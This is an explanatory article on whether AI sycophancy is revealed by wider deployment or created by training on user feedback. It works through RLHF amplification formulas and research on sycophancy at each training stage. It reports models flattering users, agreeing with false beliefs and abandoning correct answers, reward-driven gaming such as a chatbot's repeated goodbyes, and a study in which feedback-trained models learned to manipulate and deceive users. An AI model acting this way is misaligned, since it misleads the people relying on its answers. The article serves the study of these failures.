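# When feedback strengthens a tendency an AI model already had: is the failure revealed or created?

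## What does it mean to say that deployment revealed or created an AI failure?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT around these models, and some of the chatbots' faults become widely known only after release. Two such faults are needless length and sycophancy, which means agreeing with, giving way to or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

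When a fault appears late, people tend to explain it in one of two ways. One explanation is that the model had the fault all along and only a large number of users could find it, so deployment (release to real users) revealed the failure. The other is that the model acquired the fault after release because the company trained it further on users' reactions, so deployment created the failure. Some cases fit neither explanation well, such as a model that has a slight tendency towards flattery at release and a strong one six months later.

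### From raw text to released product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a chatbot. The longest stage is pretraining. Over weeks or months, a network processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the training procedure adjusts the network to predict the examples better. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with three more questions, as an exam paper would.

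Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to imitate example conversations. They then do preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Usually they use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores is meant to match how often people prefer one answer to the other. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

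In practice, a company combines several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind them: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends partly on which scores the company uses and how much weight it gives each one.

After release, developers collect user feedback and fine-tune the model again, and a product can keep its name while the model underneath changes. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and over the next year issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training (the training stages that follow pretraining). So "the released model" has to mean one particular checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training.

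### More users, and users as teachers

After a model is released, far more people use it, in far more situations than any test covered, and their reactions may become training data. Only the training changes the model, but wider use and training can both bring a fault to light in the same month, so they are easy to confuse.

Numbers alone can do a great deal. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. They give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

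1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose each query has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once, while a million queries almost certainly will, even though the model hasn't changed.

Jones and colleagues showed that failures that appear late in this way are partly predictable. They measured the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries and extrapolated to a larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it can't predict what happens when users send different kinds of queries. A company that tests only short, polite questions in English can miss a fault that long, angry conversations bring out,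 however many questions it asks.

Feedback, by contrast, changes what the model does the next time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in a live product, Meta's chatbot. Users could put a heart, a "Love" reaction, on an answer, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict those hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (none, 0.1 or 0.3), alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

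In live trials, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. The share of answers containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% with a little and 2.8% with more. Users had not asked for farewells, but they tended to leave a heart as a conversation ended, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, in some conversations turn after turn.

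### Freezing the model at release

Whether deployment revealed or created a failure depends on whether the failure would have appeared if the company had never trained the model again after release, and the same people had used it for the same purposes and for just as long. If it would have, deployment revealed it. Feedback created the failure if it appeared in the model that was trained further on feedback but would not have appeared without that training.

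A hypothetical pharmacy assistant illustrates a revealed failure. In testing, it converts doses correctly for 3,000 questions, all of which give body weight in kilograms. After release, a few dozen customers a week give their weight in stones, and the assistant gets the dose wrong. A copy frozen at release makes the same mistake for the same customers. So the disposition, meaning what the model tends to do in given conditions, was already there at release, before any customer gave a weight in stones.

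A hypothetical recipe assistant illustrates a created failure. At release, it never claims to have cooked anything. Users give more thumbs-up votes to answers that sound personal, and the company trains the assistant on those votes. Its answers drift from "many people enjoy this" to "I love this dish", and after some months it is telling people that it made the stew for its own children. The company puts a year of real questions to the copy frozen before this training and finds no such claim, so wider use alone could not have revealed the failure.

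Laboratory work suggests that something similar can happen with worse behaviour than inventing children. In the simulated experiments of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained to win positive feedback developed strategies for manipulating particular users, often without scoring much higher on standard sycophancy tests. We can say that training created this behaviour only if we also know that the starting model didn't manipulate users in this way.

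A workable definition treats a disposition as absent when no realistic amount of use would bring it out at a noticeable rate. A language model draws its words from a probability distribution, so almost any sentence has some tiny chance of appearing. Jones and colleagues found that even prompts a model nearly always refuses can yield a harmful answer if someone repeats them often enough. If a one-in-a-trillion chance counted as a disposition, feedback could hardly ever create a new one.

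Amplification, an increase in the strength or frequency of a disposition that was already present, is harder to classify as revealed or created. For example, a hypothetical assistant flatters its users in 2 of every 100 answers on the day of release. The company then trains it on thumbs-up votes, and afterwards it flatters them in 29 of every 100. A steady reward for flattering answers is enough to produce this increase.

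The freeze test gives a mixed result. A frozen copy would have kept flattering users in 2 of every 100 answers, or 20,000 times in a million, so wide use would certainly have revealed the tendency. But the deployed model flattered users 290,000 times in the same number of answers, and 270,000 of those cases would not have existed without the feedback. Freezing the model would have left a different failure, because users might have shrugged off an occasional odd compliment, whereas at 29 in 100 they can no longer tell whether the assistant's praise means anything.

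The original tendency in this example is a latent disposition, which is present but so weak, rare or held back that ordinary use seldom shows it. A tester who read 50 answers would have had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no flattery. Something may also be holding a tendency back, as OpenAI believed its main reward signal had done before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Whether a failure counts as revealed or created depends a good deal on when the model is frozen for comparison. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure amplification from the model before preference training, which is usually well before release. They define a model's sycophancy as the average rate at which it endorses the user's belief on prompts where that belief is false, and they ask whether preference training raises that rate. By that measure, a habit may be largely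 created by training, yet it would count as revealed if the model were frozen at release, because the habit would already be present. Both findings can be correct because they use different checkpoints as the baseline.

Shapira and colleagues also write that optimization pressure, or how strongly training pushes a model towards high scores, "can amplify but does not create these biases". They argue that the bias must therefore come from the reward, which in preference training comes from human judgements. So they are not saying that the fault was in the model all along. A model that starts with a few flattering answers among many candid ones can end up giving mostly flattering ones because of what people chose to reward.

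### Being able to flatter and tending to flatter

Almost any chatbot will lavishly praise a mediocre poem if asked. That shows the model can flatter, but the failure is flattering a user who wanted to know whether the poem was any good. The freeze test therefore has to measure whether the frozen model flatters users who haven't asked for it, in the conditions in which people use it. If the test only measured whether the released model could flatter, nearly every case of sycophancy would count as revealed.

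*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) makes the same separation mathematically. It uses "propensities" for systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as sycophancy. More of a capability never makes a model do worse, so a model that is better at arithmetic does at least as well on every sum. But a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. The paper gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays most on average, but an overcautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500.

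They therefore give each task a lower and an upper limit, and model the chance of success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower limit and the other falling at the upper. Success is likely only between the limits. Agreement with users plausibly has this shape too. Users are often right, so an assistant that always contradicts them is as useless as one that never does.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed the propensities of six families of models up or down and measured how far they moved. Propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone. The tests covered colour preference, attitude to risk, sociability and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, but not sycophancy, so the band for flattery remains an extrapolation. If tendencies move this readily, new instructions or a new memory feature may change a frozen model's behaviour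 without further training, and a freeze test is fair only if those stay the same.

### What depends on the label

Calling a failure revealed or created partly assigns blame for it. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, drive up engagement and build dependency. This is a claim about where the sycophancy came from, and it fits a habit created by training on users' approval much better than one that the model picked up from its pretraining text and nobody noticed.

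An earlier letter used the same idea to define sycophancy. In December 2025, Attorneys General wrote to 13 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and described sycophancy as what happens when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), they warned of liability under existing state laws, including those against marketing defective products, and said companies have duties both during design and after release. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy by what the answers contain, but the letter's definition adds a motive, and so assumes an origin for the behaviour before anyone has examined a checkpoint.

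The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, contains a test close to the freeze question. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect lies in software, including updates, that it still controls.

The label also affects how the company tries to fix the failure. If wider use revealed the failure, broader testing might have caught it, and changing the feedback would not fix it. If feedback created it, no test of the released model could have found it, and the company has to change what it rewards. With the assistant whose failure rate rose from 2 in 100 to 29 in 100, a careful tester could have found the fault at the lower rate, but would also have needed to know that, of all the model's small faults, this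 was the one users were about to reward.

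## How does feedback turn a weak tendency into a strong one?

In the hypothetical assistant above, the jump from 2 flattering answers in every 100 to 29 follows from a short formula for training that aims for both a high average reward and a model that stays close to the one it started from. Developers want the second aim because a reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike any it learned from. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists problems that early chat models showed when the optimization was too strong, including hedging, apologizing needlessly and repeating the word "Javascript" over and over.

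### Old probability times a factor for reward

Shapira and colleagues combine the two aims into one quantity to maximize, the average reward minus (1/β) × KL. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, the checkpoint from before this round of preference training. β is the optimization pressure. When β is large, the KL penalty is small, and training can move the model a long way for a little more reward. Many papers instead multiply the penalty by β, so in those papers a large β means weak pressure.

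For each prompt, exactly one set of probabilities maximizes this quantity:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and exp is the exponential function, so each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by the same factor. With β = 1, one extra point multiplies it by about 2.7 and three extra points by about 20. Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines of calculus. In effect, the derivation finds the point where shifting a little more probability towards a high-scoring answer raises the penalty as much as the reward.

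Now take some feature of an answer, such as how strongly it endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the average of that feature by exactly

Cov(feature, exp(β × r)) ÷ Z

The covariance, Cov, is computed over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with more of the feature also tend to have larger reward weights. Training therefore strengthens flattery when flattering answers are more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall.

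If the feature is a yes-or-no matter, the change in its probability becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is the old probability of flattery, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over flattering answers and m₀ is the same average over the rest. Flattery increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if it is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never or almost always flatters. A model that is sure of its facts whatever the user believes gives training very little to amplify. (The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would hold p at its old value.)

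### From 2% to 29%, and then to 89%

Suppose p is 0.02, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 20. Then Z is 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.38, and p rises by 0.02 × 0.98 × 19 ÷ 1.38, or 0.27, so flattery goes from 2% to 29%. The calculation is easier with odds. Flattery starts at odds of 2 to 98, and multiplying by 20 gives 40 to 98, which is 40 out of 138, or 29%. A second round with the same 20-fold advantage makes the odds 800 to 98, or 89%.

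The second round starts from the model that the first one produced. If the reward stays the same, two rounds at pressure β give the same model as one round at 2β, because the exponentials multiply. So the penalty for moving away restrains a company less than it seems to if each update measures the distance from the previous update. The factor of 20 may not last, though. Users who enjoyed an occasional compliment could tire of one in every third answer and stop rewarding it. (Training new models on text that older ones wrote is a separate loop.)

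A mild preference can produce a twentyfold advantage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into scores, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If people choose the flattering answer 65% of the time, the gap is about 0.6, which becomes a factor of slightly more than 20 at β = 5. At β = 10, a 58% preference is enough. Shapira and colleagues used values of β from 1 to 100 in their calculations.

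The effect of feedback also depends on how the flattery is spread over prompts, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. The rise to 29% assumes a 2% chance of flattery on every prompt. If the assistant instead flatters half the time on 4% of prompts, such as those where people share their poems, and never on the rest, the average is still 2%. But the same factor of 20 now raises flattery on those prompts from 50% to 95%, and the overall rate only to 3.8%. The overall rate can therefore grow far more when the tendency is weak on every prompt than when it is already strong on a few, and a weak, evenly spread tendency is also harder for a tester to notice.

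Weak and strong pressure can push a tendency in opposite directions. Suppose every flattering answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 candid answers score 0 and the hundredth, a superb correction, scores 10. Flattering answers average 1 and candid answers 0.1, so weak pressure increases flattery. At β = 1, however, the superb correction raises m₀ to about 221, while m₁ is only 2.7, and flattery almost disappears. Similarly, a few extremely high-scoring flattering answers can make strong pressure increase flattery even when candid answers score higher on average. A company that compares average scores may therefore be wrong about whether feedback will increase or reduce flattery.

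### Very rare answers and impossible ones

Two rounds at a factor of 20 raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour to only about one in 2.5 million. It would take seven such rounds to raise it past one half.

If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it, because the reward only multiplies the probability the answer already has. The KL penalty also prevents an increase, since it is infinite for any model that gives some probability to an answer the starting model could never give. This case rarely arises for chatbots, because almost any text has some chance of appearing, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes it doesn't occur.

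In practice, a behaviour can be too rare for feedback to strengthen, because training can reward only the answers that the model writes. Best-of-N selection, a simple alternative to retraining, has a similar limit. The model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 2% chance of being flattering and N is 16, at least one answer flatters in about 28% of cases, so selection can't push the rate above that. A training run that produced a hundred million answers would most likely never include a one-in-a-billion behaviour.

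Other departures from the formula allow more change. The formula adjusts each prompt's probabilities separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding warmth in one kind of conversation can make it common in another where it was very rare. Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye turn after turn, may be an example. Developers can also drop the penalty, which removes the starting model from the objective. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) replaces the usual penalty with one that measures the divergence in the other direction, which lets training reach high-reward answers that the starting model rarely gives. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the limit no longer applies when the range of reachable answers expands. A model that acts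 in an environment and gets results back may do things it would not have written unprompted.

One small experiment suggests that ordinary training often stays near the formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training raised first-try success by 2.1 percentage points, but when each model had 64 tries per problem, the original solved more problems. The experiment was a single run, and it measured the model's ability rather than its conduct.

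### Why agreeable answers might score higher

The formula takes the reward as given. In preference training, the reward comes from people's choices between answers. If both answers flatter the user, or neither does, the choice provides no information about which kind the reward model should favour. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that people prefer the endorsing answer, and they call the average over all of a prompt's mixed pairs the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, endorsing answers get the higher average reward exactly when this statistic is positive. Real reward models fit imperfectly, so the statistic has to exceed a margin that grows with the error.

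Flattery can win most of the votes and the statistic can still be negative. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so excessive that it loses 99% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. Balancing the data politically does not help, because the bias is towards whoever is asking and can be positive for users on both sides of the same dispute.

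*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides older evidence for such a bias. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

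Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, come closer to the mixed-pair statistic. They marked answers that endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correcting. The shares they report imply that such an answer beat one without the fault about 58% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These preferences are slight, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly doubt that people broadly reward flattery. But with β = 10, a 58% preference becomes a factor of 20, provided that people are voting for the agreement itself and not for some other quality that tends to come with it.

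A rater may prefer a wrong answer because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's false belief and so thinks the agreeable answer is correct. Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst under "author-coupled" labelling, where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as when users give a thumbs-up to answers to their own questions.

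The three data sets allow a rough comparison. Chatbot Arena's voters are visitors to a public site who judge answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's paid raters judged answers as if they had written the requests. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), so they can't all have written the prompt they judged. On false claims about morals and relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. The conjecture predicts this order, but across all claims the gap is larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. And when Arena users with a false belief seemed open to correction, the less agreeable answer did slightly better. The data sets also differ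 in their topics, answers and instructions, so the comparison can't settle much.

Studies of people judging their own conversations show that they tend to favour agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in both hypothetical and live exchanges, so taking part in a live conversation did not obviously add to the effect. By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues asked raters to judge replies to somebody else's misconception, they usually preferred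 a helpful correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. None of these studies properly tested whether people favour agreement more in their own conversations, which would require showing the same prompts and answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers.

### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken user. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user doubted the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly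 30–40% of prompts.

So the reward favoured correction on most prompts but favoured the error on a large minority. The figure is rough because the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. The three reward models were also small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters). *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer stopped favouring it when the user suggested a wrong one. On one set of questions, the rate was 58% for a small older model and 12% for a newer one.

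In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues separated the prompts where the reward tilted towards agreement from those where it tilted towards correction, then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group and fell on the second. This was partly inevitable, because the same reward model was used both to measure the tilt and to select the answers. But the experiment also showed that a tilt measured on one model's staged answers carried over to another model's ordinary ones. The researchers also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than in the fine-tuned model it came from.

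A reward can also weaken a tendency overall. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that selecting answers with Starling-RM, a reward model trained entirely on AI-generated preferences, made feedback on users' work less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that with the Claude 2 reward model, best-of-N selection reduced how often models repeated users' mistakes, but reinforcement learning increased it. The two tests used different starting models and prompts, which may explain the difference.

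### Does optimization amplify without creating?

Read literally, the claim that optimization amplifies biases but does not create them rules out almost nothing, because even a behaviour whose probability rose from one in a billion to more than half would count as amplified. Shapira and colleagues mean, more narrowly, that if training magnifies flattery, the reward must favour it.

But the reward comes largely from outside the starting model, and it determines the direction of the change. If the same assistant starts with flattery at 2% and the reward is reversed so that it divides the odds by 20, flattery falls to 0.1%. We could not have predicted from the starting model alone whether flattery would rise or fall.

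Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. They trained copies of one small model on scores from an AI judge and varied only the judge's marking instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one set of instructions favoured the value and another favoured its opposite. None of the requests for these instructions mentioned sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour its opposite. The gap was 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. With randomly chosen values, the gap went in both directions. Still, all the copies started from the same model, so the instructions must account for the difference.

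A model can also be trained with no outside information. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes a method in which the reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability of giving it, so likely answers become likelier. An assistant whose flattering answers are unlikely would then flatter less. To get from 2% to 29%, training needs a signal that ranks flattering answers above the model's usual ones.

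That signal can come from an AI judge instead of human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the preferences of a judge that used a written constitution discouraging sycophancy, but the fitted reward still favoured sycophancy.

A reward model is also not wholly independent of pretraining, because it usually starts as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues traced the wider pattern to the pretrained models' probabilities. They studied words for values,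 not agreement with users. If a tendency to agree is inherited in the same way, pretraining affects both the old probability in the formula and the reward that multiplies it.

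## Was flattery in the models before preference training?

Reward can only multiply a tendency that the starting model already has, so the size of that tendency before preference training matters. The first attempts to measure it gave conflicting results. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on short introductions from imaginary users who stated opinions on politics, philosophy or research, each followed by a question with two possible answers. Large models favored the answer that matched the user's opinion even before any RLHF, and RLHF did little to change this. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Only some later, instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites both results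 among the reasons the origin of sycophancy is still in dispute.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of test to Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Among the base models, agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% from 62 to 540 billion. SFT on written instructions then raised the smallest model's agreement by 26%, although that training used no preference data. The fine-tuned models rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 when asked about it plainly, but tended to accept it from a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training examples may not have taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

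Much of the case for blaming flattery on preferences comes from Sharma and colleagues, who compared replies to 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. These sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

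### Three models, one stage at a time

Researchers need a checkpoint from the end of each training stage to separate the stages' effects, but most developers don't publish these. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers do.

They ran three tests. In the first, the model answers a mathematical or medical question and a simulated user disputes the answer with growing force, starting with plain disagreement and ending with a citation. The score is how often the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The second is Perez and colleagues' opinion test, on which a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. In the third, people ask for advice or describe their own conduct, and the score averages several signs of flattery, such as comforting someone other readers had judged to be in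 the wrong.

| Test | Model | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up right answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
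| Flattery in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after SFT is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training on opinions, because a model scores 50% on them by chance. Preference training took Tülu 3 from 34.8 to 42 points above chance, so 83% of the final excess over chance was present before preference training. About half was present in the base model.

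Sycophancy began at different stages depending on the test. Base models already matched the user's opinion well above chance. Flattery in advice rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, although one part of it, accepting the user's premise, was already common in base models. Giving up right answers was most common in base models and became rarer with SFT, but the decline was uneven. SmolLM3's rate fell to 24.5% during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. The largest rise after SFT was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's opinion score. It happened after preference training, during a final round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

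Yang and colleagues also scored training examples for sycophancy, using the difference between a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring data sets for each model were all SFT data. These results measure how much sycophantic text a model was trained on, which may not match how much that text affected it. Preference training works on the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer, and in all three models' data the chosen answers scored higher on average.

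### How OLMo 3 learned to back down

Preference training moved OLMo 3 by only 3.3 points on the test of right answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the same stages in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and found a much larger change. They took 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as telling the model it was wrong and should acknowledge the mistake. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to switch after DPO, as it did in Yang and colleagues' test.

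The increase in OLMo 3 came from the models used to write its preference data, not from people who liked being agreed with. For about half of that data, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected answer, expecting the larger model's answers to be better. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on this half of the data alone, it gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

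Yet the data contained no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 conversations, usually to ask for something the model had missed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a second search that also failed to find the source. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy detector reduced the behaviour only slightly. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole data set. If so, scoring examples one at a time, as Yang and colleagues did, could miss it.

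The preference training in these results was not all based on human judgments. An AI judge picked the winners in Tülu 3's preference data and in most of the rest of OLMo 3's. So in at least two of Yang and colleagues' three models, we can learn little from the preference stage about what human raters reward, and nothing about what users reward with a thumbs-up after release. In the human data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the chosen and rejected answers were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of pairs, depending on the data set. They add that raters who rightly prefer agreement with true claims may still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

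### Deferring to a claim and giving up an answer

Yao and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. A model may defer to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B"), or it may answer first and then give in when the user objects, which they call capitulation. They measured both in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. All questions were multiple-choice, so they could read the probability of each option directly.

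This allowed them to separate the influence of a claim from the firmness of the original answer. They define the model's lead as the log-odds of its own answer over the option the user names, and the push as the amount by which the claim reduces that lead:

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The named option can win only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a claim has a push of 2 on both a base model and the assistant made from it. The base model changes its answer because its lead was only 1, while the assistant keeps its answer because its lead was 5. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, so assistants often changed their answers less than their base models did without being any less open to influence.

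Every base model deferred to claims and ranked them much as its descendants did, with a professor's word above that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four data sets, and the base model and its released descendant agreed on the order in 196 of 200 cases. But the deference in base models was weak. Mentioning B as an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Beyond the effect of a mention, the professor's word or the user's opinion added about one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. After post-training, this added effect was two to four units in three lineages but had hardly changed in the Llama 3.1 lineage.

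The results for capitulation were different. The user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative answer. Base models kept nearly all of their firmest answers and gave up at most about one in five of their least firm ones, except for Qwen2.5, which gave up more of the least firm. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Capitulation had already appeared after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

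Yao and colleagues write that capitulation "cannot be called an amplification of something the base models do". That fits the firmly held answers, which the base models gave up at a rate close to zero. The claim is too strong for loosely held answers, because the base models gave up one in five of those, a tendency any tester would notice.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found even less flattery in base models. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier answer, and counted how often a model switched from a right answer to the wrong one the cue pointed to. The Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times, and the finished assistant about 5,950 times. In four of five model families, the base model's count was under 4% of the assistant's.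 The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model switched more often than its assistant.

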